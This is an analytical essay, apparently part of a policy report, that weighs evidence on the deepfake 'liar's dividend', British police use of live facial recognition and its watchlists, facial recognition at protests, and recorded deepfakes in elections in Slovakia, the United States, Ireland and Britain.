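Deborah Bergamini's report for the Council of Europe warned that people who encounter enough manipulation may stop believing any source. Critics of deepfakes have long relied on a 2020 experiment to support this claim, but its effect on trust was tiny.

Two British researchers showed 2,005 British adults versions of a well-known video in which a synthetic Barack Obama crudely insults Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, in which a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice, and the rest saw one of two shorter cuts without the reveal. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, only about 16% said yes, with no significant difference between the versions. But 35% and 37% of those who saw the shorter cuts said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also reported less trust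 in news on social media.

The deceptive cuts lowered trust by about 0.015 points on a four-point scale through the uncertainty they caused, and had no other measurable effect on trust. Every participant watched some version of the fake, so the experiment can't show whether the deepfake lowered trust or the explanation raised it. The experiment is decent evidence that a crude early deepfake could confuse people, but very slight evidence that it made them distrust the news.

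The liar's dividend has been tested more thoroughly. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Participants read about the remark, though in two of the experiments some watched the video instead. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while the other blamed political opponents and invited supporters to back the politician.

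Against a written report, both denials raised support for the politician by around a fifth of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Denial worked better than apologising, and it won over some people from the other party. In one experiment with a clearer question about belief, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36%.

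Denials of video mostly failed. In February 2021, neither the claim that nobody can know what is true nor the appeal to supporters helped. In November 2022 the first claim failed again, but the appeal to supporters raised support by 0.14 of a standard deviation. Schiff and colleagues could not say why. The congressional elections had just taken place, which may have made people more partisan. Deepfakes were also better known by then, as the share of people who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. If familiarity was the reason, the liar's dividend has probably grown since. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* (2024), the same three researchers wrote that denials of video were "currently" less believable than denials of text, which rightly left room for change.

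The result may not apply to other kinds of scandal. All four scandals tested involved offensive remarks, which a politician can plausibly claim were invented. The experiments did not test denials against evidence such as bank records of a bribe or witnesses to a crime. Fact-checking could also eliminate the gain from lying, so a politician who tries this in a country with an active press is taking a risk.

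More recent evidence suggests that false warnings can also make viewers doubt genuine video. In an experiment with 788 people in its second wave, Marquart's team found that calling an authentic video misinformation lowered its credibility for at least three days. The label did not change people's views on the policy in the video, and people found the harsher charge of deliberate disinformation less believable than the charge of misinformation. Clark and Lewandowsky also put their specific warning on genuine confessions. This cut the share of viewers who relied on the official's video from 89.7% to 65.8% but made little difference for the influencer's. The false warning appeared to come from a social media platform, and viewers may well trust such a warning more than a denial from the person accused.

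WashU reports that in the 2020 clip-sorting test, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed that a genuine recording of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president was real. The gap looks like ordinary partisanship. People were dismissing inconvenient video before most of them had seen a good deepfake, and deepfakes give them a better excuse to do so.

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation was right to warn senators about the liar's dividend, but the evidence for it is strongest for written reports, which people could deny even if deepfakes did not exist. There is less evidence for Bergamini's larger fear, that people will stop believing anything. The denials in Schiff and colleagues' experiments left trust in the media unchanged, even when they helped the politician. Trust was already low, at between 23% and 33% of participants, so it may have had little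 room to fall.

A committee report that says only that deepfakes are everywhere could make matters slightly worse, because it is also a general warning. The general warning in the table contained no information about the specific video participants watched, and it did not make them more likely to call the video fake. But it did make them less willing to judge the official guilty, even when the confession was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether.

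### One viewing, on request

Almost every experiment here measures people shortly after they have watched a single fake. A real campaign could repeat the same lie for weeks, through different accounts and in different forms, and friends could pass it on. Repetition makes claims familiar, and people often mistake familiarity for truth. In Hameleers's experiments, a second viewing deepened the damage to Pelosi but not to Buma, and it did not make the Pelosi fake more believable. Participants saw the fake only twice in a week, far less exposure than a campaign could produce. All these experiments could miss slow effects, such as a gradual loss of faith in all recordings.

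Repeated exposure may have little effect, however. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested AI persuasion over a much longer period, though not with deepfakes.

Other features of the experiments exaggerate the danger. Researchers pay people to watch, and exclude or discount inattentive participants. Schiff and colleagues kept participants on the page for at least ten seconds, and in their second video experiment 99% clicked to play the clip. Outside the laboratory, most people never see a given fake. In Canada's 2025 election, most deepfakes reached small audiences, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). People who come across one may scroll past it or see the candidate's rebuttal next to it.

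A 20% fall in voting intention among people who have just watched a fake is therefore a poor guide to an election result. If one voter in a hundred saw the video and all of them reacted as strongly as the most affected participants in Ireland, the candidate would lose about 0.2% of their votes. That could decide a very close race, and the loss would be larger if the video spread widely. The experiments don't support Toby Walsh's view that deepfakes do little harm on their own, at least for the person in the video, but they suggest that a fake's reach matters more than its quality.

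## What police use of live facial recognition has shown

Police records of live facial recognition include the numbers of alerts and arrests, which can show how often the cameras pick out the wrong person on a real street. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, so the records cannot show how often the cameras miss someone.

The Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) counts 3 deployments in 2020, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using it.

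### A year of scanning in London

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that between September 2024 and September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded 10 false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force says it arrested nobody because of a false alert.

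A rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces is far lower than the 1 in 6,000 that Mansfield estimated for NEC's software at its default threshold with a watchlist of 10,000. The police probably use a stricter threshold, which would also make the system miss more people on the watchlist.

About 1% of the year's alerts in London would have been false if every correct alert had led to an arrest. The real share is lower because many correct alerts end without one. The campaigners' older estimate that 89% of British alerts were wrong therefore no longer describes London.

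The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share had been 40%, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about 1 time in 80, and Black people make up much less than 40% of London's population. The watchlist, rather than the software, could explain the imbalance. If a high proportion of the people on it are Black, an innocent Black passer-by is more likely to resemble one of them.

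More recent totals are similar. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that there had been 12 false alerts in the previous year and more than 2,100 arrests to date.

Garbett counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and another 925 people whom officers stopped but took no further action against. With so few false alerts, nearly all of those 925 must have been correctly matched to the watchlist. Some were probably under court-imposed conditions and were complying with them. The mayor told Garbett that officers need not record such a stop, so someone who is late for work because of one may have no proof to show an employer.

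The arrests vary greatly in seriousness. Fourteen months after a court banned a convicted stalker from using software that hid his browsing history, the cameras flagged him in Lewisham. Officers found he had a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months. In another case, police arrested a 36-year-old woman for missing a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was probably about 15. Of the people arrested in the year to September 2025, the courts wanted 549 and the force wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*.

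Garbett writes that theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and similar conditions. The force's annual report lists no arrests for terrorism, and officers told Garbett in 2026 that no missing people were on the watchlists. In 2023 the mayor defended the technology partly as a way to identify suspected terrorists and find vulnerable people. The London record offers little support for those two justifications, although police have caught some dangerous offenders with the cameras.

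### What happened to crime in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used cameras mounted on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London, instead of on vans. The cameras scanned about 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. It also cites the force's figures showing that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

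Recorded crime fell, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the cameras. The police chose Croydon partly because it had a lot of crime, and when crime in an area is unusually high, it often falls again without intervention. Crime may also have been falling elsewhere in London, where the force announced a record-low murder rate in January 2026. Each deployment also put officers on the street to make arrests, and their presence alone might have deterred some offences.

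The cameras were off most of the time. The pilot produced one arrest for every 35 minutes of deployment, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. With 173 arrests in six months, that works out at about 100 hours of scanning, or roughly 2% of the time. To cut all crime by a tenth, the cameras would have needed an effect that lasted between deployments. This might have happened if the police removed a few prolific offenders, or if people grew wary because the cameras could have been running. More than 60% of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon, which fits the first explanation. But 37 of the arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, and it is less obvious how those would reduce local crime.

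The comparison could also understate the effect of face-scanning, because police had already used face-scanning vans in Croydon before the pilot. By January 2026, deployments there since the start of 2024 had led to 249 arrests, just over 100 of them from the pilot. The crime figures therefore compare fixed cameras with a period when vans were already scanning faces occasionally.

A better test would compare Croydon with a control area, a similar town centre without the cameras, over the same months. If crime in the control area had fallen by 8%, the cameras could account for a fall of only about 2.5 percentage points in Croydon. Researchers would also check whether offenders had moved to nearby streets and how much the figures had varied over several earlier years. The earlier years matter especially for the 21% fall, because it is based on fewer offences, so chance affects it more, and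 because it depends on victims reporting them.

The force said it would evaluate the pilot, but the policing minister told Parliament in 2026 that the Home Office had not formally assessed whether the cameras reduce local crime. The force had good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but much weaker evidence that they prevent crime. It planned more fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

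### Who is on the watchlist

The Metropolitan Police may put four broad groups on a watchlist: people wanted by the courts, people who have committed a serious crime, people under court orders, and offenders the authorities supervise because of the risk they pose, such as sex offenders.

At the Notting Hill Carnival, a festival of Caribbean culture in west London, the police used the cameras largely to check on supervised offenders. In 2025 officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders around the event and found three in breach of their conditions. They made 61 arrests in all. In 2026 they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7, the Home Office reports. The police had correctly identified the other 79 as people on the list but had no grounds to arrest them. These checks supervise known offenders rather than search for fugitives, and they require the police to scan everyone else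 who walks past. Supporters can argue that the police should be checking on sex offenders in a crowd.

The cameras now find the right people, unlike in the earlier year at Carnival that Silkie Carlo described to the human rights committee. Garbett objects to the deployments because Carnival has its roots in anti-racism and many Black Londoners already feel over-policed. In 2025 the police kept the cameras outside Carnival's boundaries, on the routes to and from it, but that may matter little to people who have to pass a camera to get there.

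The watchlists have also grown. Garbett writes that nearly every one is longer than the one before, and at a five-hour deployment in July 2024 there were almost 50 people on the watchlist for every face scanned. The force had said that it draws up each list according to the location, purpose and intelligence for that deployment, but Garbett suspects that it simply adds names to a standing list. The steady growth is consistent with that, but the number of wanted people could also have risen. If she is right, many of the people added have little chance of walking past, and a smaller share of alerts will be correct. The government's planned law would let officers use the technology only where they believe wanted people "could be present", which is an easy test to meet in a city of nine million people.

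Garbett reports that in December 2025 journalists at Liberty Investigates found that police had also put hundreds of under-18s on watchlists, some as young as 12, with an average of 105 on each list. The force could not give a total, but Garbett infers that it may be in the thousands. If the average held for all 231 London deployments in 2025, the lists would have had about 24,000 entries for children, but the same child can appear on several lists, so the number of individual children could be far smaller. Since the force's lists held no missing people in 2026, the children on them were probably there as suspects or offenders rather than for their own protection.

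Where the police deploy live facial recognition determines which innocent people they scan. In 2025, they made 145 deployments in wards where the share of White residents was below the London average and 86 in wards where it was above. Garbett considers this evidence of bias, but it is weak evidence because Westminster, which has had the most deployments of any borough since 2020, is full of shoppers, commuters and tourists who live elsewhere. The police also say they mostly go to places with high or rising crime.

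Garbett's point about local consent is harder to dismiss. Newham's elected council voted in January 2023 against police use of live facial recognition in the borough, but the police have since used it there 31 times.

### Other police forces

According to the list in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, 14 of the 43 local forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by June 2026. Bedfordshire had lent its vans to Cambridgeshire. Results differ a great deal between the forces.

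British Transport Police's pilot at London railway stations had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, producing one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but the technology had not directly led to any arrests.

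| Deployment | Faces scanned | Result | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 arrests | 10 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | about 470,000 | 173 arrests | 1 |
| London railway stations, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | no arrests | 1 |
| Sussex, about three months | 180,000 | 61 correct alerts | 0 |

The Sussex figures are the force's own, as reported in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

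At Croydon's rate, half a million faces would have led to about 180 arrests. The railway police had a similar rate of false alerts, so a general software failure is not the obvious explanation for the shortfall. Perhaps few of the people on their fairly short watchlists caught trains from those stations, or the cameras might have missed some who did. Deployment records can't show which happened.

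The technology's performance in South Wales has also changed considerably. South Wales Police says it has had no false alerts for several years and has never made a wrongful arrest because of the technology, according to Computer Weekly. Essex Police, by contrast, had already paused its deployments when the data protection regulator, the ICO, arrived to audit it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

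The regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The recommendations covered retrospective as well as live facial recognition. Some concerned good practice rather than legal compliance, so the total is not a count of legal breaches. The recommendations suggest that a force can have a low rate of false alerts and still manage people's data poorly.

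More forces want to start using live facial recognition. In August 2026, eight campaign groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plan to introduce the technology (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

### Councils and shops

Police figures do not cover the growing use of face-scanning by other organisations. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (August 2026) revealed that Preston and North Tyneside councils were each operating more than 100 cameras that scan faces in real time. Preston said it used them against crime, violence and anti-social behaviour.

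Anti-social behaviour can include nuisances that are not crimes, so the councils' aim is broader than the search for wanted suspects that police forces usually emphasise. The cameras can also come with software to detect weapons, trespass or "aggressive behaviour", and the buyer chooses which functions to switch on. A council can therefore get face-scanning as part of an ordinary camera upgrade, without the van and signs that make a police deployment visible.

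Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops, is introducing software that can send people's photographs straight to the police without their knowledge, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026). Carlo called the company's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system". A shopkeeper who recognises a violent thief has good reason to call the police, but with this software a private company would decide whose face triggers a report, under rules that no police superintendent has approved.

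Page (2026) argues in *Two cameras two rules should law reform cover private facial recognition* that the new law should cover businesses because, like the police, they scan people in public places. The Home Office's consultation covered only law enforcement, but in November 2026 the department promised a separate legal code for private users.

### Facial recognition and protest

Moscow offers the clearest example of police using facial recognition against peaceful dissent. In August 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted that the police had used facial recognition. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, police also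 detained activists and journalists as they entered the metro, sometimes before any protest had begun. The software worked as intended in these cases, and greater accuracy would have made things worse for the protesters.

Russia's use of facial recognition shows what the technology makes possible, but Russia was not a functioning democracy, so its example doesn't show what elected governments will do. Hungary is closer to the committees' concerns. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the police to ban events such as Budapest Pride, a march for the rights of gay and transgender people, and to use facial recognition to identify anyone who attended despite a ban. Attendees risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The march went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would take no action against the participants.

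The Hungarian government had created a power to identify peaceful marchers but did not carry out its threat against that crowd. The threat may have kept some people at home, although the turnout suggests that many came anyway. The case also shows a weakness in the British demand for a specific law, because Hungary had one, and such a law protects protesters only if it limits what the police may do.

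Police in the United States have already misused live facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police in New Orleans had spent about two years receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras. A city ordinance allowed them to use facial recognition only to search for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police had bypassed a limit set by an elected council, though not to target protesters. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025.

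Other American cases used a stored image or a photograph taken on the spot. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that six agencies had searched for faces in images from the unrest and protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The agencies said they were looking for people suspected of crimes. If so, the searches were ordinary detective work, though the images came from crowds of people exercising their rights.

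The use of facial recognition by immigration agents is more worrying. Since 2025 they have had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that checks a person's face against government databases. In January 2026 a woman in Minnesota who had been following agents' vehicles to observe them said in a court statement that an agent addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. She said the government withdrew her trusted-traveller status three days later. Her account does not prove that the search led to the withdrawal. But if it is accurate, an agent used the technology to identify someone watching the authorities, which is much closer to the feared abuse than a mistaken alert on a shopping street.

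French police are using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Identifying rioters from recordings is easier to defend than identifying everyone at a march, because rioting is a crime. But the same footage may also show peaceful protesters, and the police could use the same software to search for them.

British police have used live facial recognition at a protest in at least one documented case. In March 2018, South Wales Police used it outside an arms fair in Cardiff where people were demonstrating. Ed Bridges, one of the demonstrators, included the deployment in his successful legal challenge. The judges objected to the force's rules and preparations but did not find that it had singled out protesters for their opinions.

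Rowley told the London Assembly in November 2025 that the Metropolitan Police had not used live facial recognition at a protest. According to Garbett, Rowley said he would be "nervous about the chilling effects" but would not rule it out for a particularly violent protest that many wanted people were likely to attend. The force itself would decide whether to use it. Fixed cameras in the West End could make that decision easier, because marches often pass through the area and the police would not need to send a van.

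## Deepfakes recorded in real elections

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. The audio played over a still picture of the pair, and the sound was so poor that its makers added subtitles.

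*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the deepfake spread. Somebody created the file after ten that morning. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a hidden account, the earliest source found. About 13,000 people saw it on his channel. At around three o'clock a former MP, Peter Marček, posted it on Facebook, which has far more Slovak users. The police issued a warning about AI fakes within about an hour, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a rebuttal shortly before ten that night. Facebook then flagged the video as false, but Marček left it on his profile.

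AFP's fact-checker counted over 100,000 views of the fake on Facebook and 30,000 on Instagram. Facebook had about 3.5 million users in Slovakia, so roughly 3% of them saw it if nobody watched it twice. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, people also forwarded it in chain emails with a transcript, and those readers are much harder to count. Tódová thought the fake was too silly for anyone to believe.

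Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and newspapers asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. The suspicion arose partly because exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) point out in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters often refused to talk to pollsters. Exit polls are also taken after people vote, so they would have reflected any votes the deepfake had changed. A gap between the exit polls and the count therefore suggests a polling error.

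Conditions in Slovakia favoured the forgers. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation. A legal "silence period" before the vote also restricted what the media could say about the campaign. On the morning the fake appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to fix the result for Šimečka's party, although Slovak officials could not prove a connection. The fake therefore matched what many people already suspected, which may have made it easier to believe but also meant there were fewer people whose minds it could change.

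The New Hampshire robocall that Australia's electoral commissioner later cited to senators went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary. A cloned version of President Biden's voice used one of his catchphrases and urged voters to skip the primary and save their votes for November, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The calls appeared to come from the number of a prominent local Democrat. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged them with an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150, according to *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator on which Starks sat, later fined Kramer.

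Starks wrote that Kramer targeted thousands of voters, while New Hampshire Public Radio reported tens of thousands of calls. Neither figure shows how many people listened to the end, believed the message or stayed at home. A false instruction about voting needs to fool people for only a day or two, without changing their opinion of anybody. A phone call also leaves no public post for a fact-checker to find.

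### Ireland's false withdrawal

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland chose a president, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video imitating a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. EDMO Ireland, which monitors disinformation, noted that it appeared just after a televised debate. A deepfake of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn, and a deepfake of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". According to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*, a fake political correspondent then said the election was cancelled and Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president.

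The account had posted other fakes. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* describes one in which a presenter announced early results showing that 56% of ballots were spoilt. Some of the videos had been on YouTube for over a month with only hundreds of views. YouTube had labelled them as synthetic, but Facebook had not.

The withdrawal video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and users shared it nearly 200 times, The Irish Times (2025) reported. It had almost 30,000 views there, according to Osborne in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*, and it also circulated on X. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had "caught it within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both accounts can be true, because the commission could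 have noticed the video hours before it was removed.

Connolly won 63% of first-preference votes to Humphreys's 29%, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. Connolly's lead of about 490,000 votes was many times the number of views the fake received on Facebook. The fake could have kept some of Connolly's supporters at home, but it did not threaten the result.

A campaign urging people to spoil their ballots had a much more visible outcome. Voters spoiled 213,738 ballots, an unprecedented 12.9% of the total. Spoiling a ballot is a legitimate protest, and presumably many voters meant it as one, but some posts promoting the campaign falsely claimed that the election was rigged. A few posts used AI images, though most of the campaign's false claims would have been just as effective in plain text.

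### Britain's elections of May 2026

The Irish video alarmed Britain's Electoral Commission. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, predicted a similar fake in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". The Irish result gives little support to that forecast, though a closer race might have turned out differently.

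The Electoral Commission tested a detection system during the May 2026 elections to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and many English councils. It said the system looked for fake audio and video that misled people about the voting process or falsely depicted candidates. Software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said the posts "didn't really have a giant effect".

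Ten posts in three million is a tiny share, but the figures do not show how many others the software missed. Police records of live facial recognition have the same limitation.

By contrast, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, by the polling company Opinium, reports that 30% of voters surveyed at the same time said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-made content about a candidate or politician. Opinium questioned 2,005 adults between 30 April and 6 May. Demos, a think tank that worked on the survey, said deepfakes are "already flooding people's social media feeds", as quoted in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026).

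The two findings are compatible because one popular video can reach millions of people, and the survey question covered jokes and labelled images as well as deceptive fakes. People also mistake real footage for fake, as volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' experiment did with about a quarter of genuine clips. The survey is good evidence that voters believe AI content is common, but weaker evidence of how much deception reached them.

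*From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a fake image of the Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin and a fake video of people in the street saying they would vote for Reform or another party, Restore. An independent candidate in Glasgow posted AI videos, labelled as "illustrative", of himself meeting voters and speaking at rallies that had never happened. When the Scottish National Party lightened a billboard in a real photograph of its leader, John Swinney, some people suspected that the whole picture was AI-made. Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign, however, was into misleading bar charts in party leaflets, and it found more than a dozen.

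Monitoring during a campaign can also miss what people have watched for months beforehand. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* cites research by the non-profit group Reset Tech on more than 150 YouTube channels that promoted stories hostile to the Labour government, including some invented accusations. The channels published over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, an average of about 21,000 per video.

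A fact-checker can rebut one false withdrawal announcement but not 56,000 videos, so these channels are a stronger reason for concern than any single British deepfake. However, their view count includes repeat views and could include viewers who can't vote in Britain, and not every video was a deepfake.

### Open attack advertisements in the United States

American campaigns have used deepfakes much more openly. In 2025 a Republican candidate in Virginia, John Reid, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him and later won the election. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York, posted a deepfake advertisement against the eventual winner and soon deleted it, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

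Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that AI-made attack advertisements were "everywhere" by June 2026. Many targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact found that the group Citizens for Sanity released six within several days. One showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of a show tune, which few viewers would mistake for a real performance. It was part of an advertising campaign that cost a six-figure sum, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

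A realistic deepfake advertisement of Talarico, made by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign body for Senate races, is harder to classify. The committee's communications director said Democrats were panicking after "seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words", according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. If the words were his, the advertisement faked a recording without inventing an opinion. It could still mislead voters about the tone, the setting or the parts left out. Democrats also use the technology, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is their most prominent user of AI videos, according to the same report.

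The sponsors of these advertisements are known and want publicity, as in the Australian state of Victoria. The advertisements confirm the fear that campaigns would treat fabricated footage of opponents as normal. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes material ranging from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes, so the number of AI advertisements is a poor measure of how many deceived anyone.

Americans could not rely on chatbots to tell them whether a clip was real. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

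All these reports predate the November 2026 vote, so they show what campaigns published but not whether it won or lost them any votes.

### AI fakes beside ordinary false claims

The most careful comparison is *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O’Brien and Culloty, 2026), a study of Ireland's presidential election. EDMO Ireland's monitors tracked accounts, keywords and hashtags for five weeks around the election, with help from fact-checkers and civil society groups. They reported anything that seemed to break a platform's own rules, but had a trained analyst examine suspected AI content first.

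| Type of content | Items reported | Items platforms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation without a main AI element | 85 | 13 |
| Illegal material, mostly photographs of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary false claims outnumbered AI content by more than three to one, and platforms were much less likely to act on them. One widely copied post attributed an invented quotation about the nomination process to a High Court judge. The monitors reported six versions to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and included a fact-check, but Meta left all six up. Most of the AI content was poor quality, with unnatural movement or flawed sound, so the well-known Connolly video was unusual.

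The count includes only what the monitors noticed, and O'Brien and Culloty say the true total is probably much higher. The monitors could not see inside closed Facebook groups they had not joined, and X took no part in the reporting scheme. The AI category included unlabelled material as well as impersonations, so not all 26 items were attempts to pass off a fake candidate as real.

Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 false or misleading items made or altered with AI, which circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classifies 94 as giving a substantially false impression and 18 as wrong only in some narrow respect. But the researchers judged that only 46 had substantial potential to cause specific harm, such as fraud, damage to health or unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none.

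The researchers studied only examples of misinformation, not the harmless pictures people share every day, so those proportions do not describe AI content in general. Many of the items also had nothing to do with elections. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every false AI video as a threat to democracy.

Incident databases need similar care. *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the Republican committee's advertisements as an AI incident. Its AI-written summary says they "are eroding voter trust" but cites no measurement. Adding up such entries would mix signed advertisements with covert fraud, and alleged harm with proven harm.

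AI can also help people deceive voters without faking anyone's face or voice, and a count of deepfakes would not include such operations. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. According to Ahmed, the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them.

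### Whether the predictions for 2024 failed

In December 2024, Tuquero (2024) explained in *‘Not the AI election’* why AI had not defined that year's American presidential campaign, which was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts had warned before the vote that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In Britain, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had affected the result of the 2024 general election. Most deepfakes in Canada's 2025 election also reached small audiences.

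The warnings for 2024 were wrong, or at least unsupported, as predictions about election results. People who issued them can answer that the warnings prompted precautions. After the New Hampshire calls, the American telecoms regulator banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and sixteen states passed laws on AI. These measures may have deterred some forgers, but nobody can observe fakes that were never made, and the same defence could be made of almost any failed forecast.

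The warnings look more accurate as predictions about the volume of deepfakes, though that volume came two years later than predicted. About six months before the 2026 midterms, Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told PolitiFact that AI was already certain to play a bigger role than in 2024, but that its actual impact "remains to be seen". Many of the earlier warnings did not distinguish between AI's role and its impact.

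Public counts are probably also too low. De Nadal and Jančárik reject the idea that a deepfake decided the Slovak election, but they are equally sceptical of claims that misinformation reaches few people. Much of it spreads through private messaging apps, where researchers can't track it, and studies that find small audiences often cover only a few countries. A small audience can also have disproportionate political influence. Politicians spread falsehoods themselves, as Harabin and Marček did, and can pretend to believe a fake is genuine.

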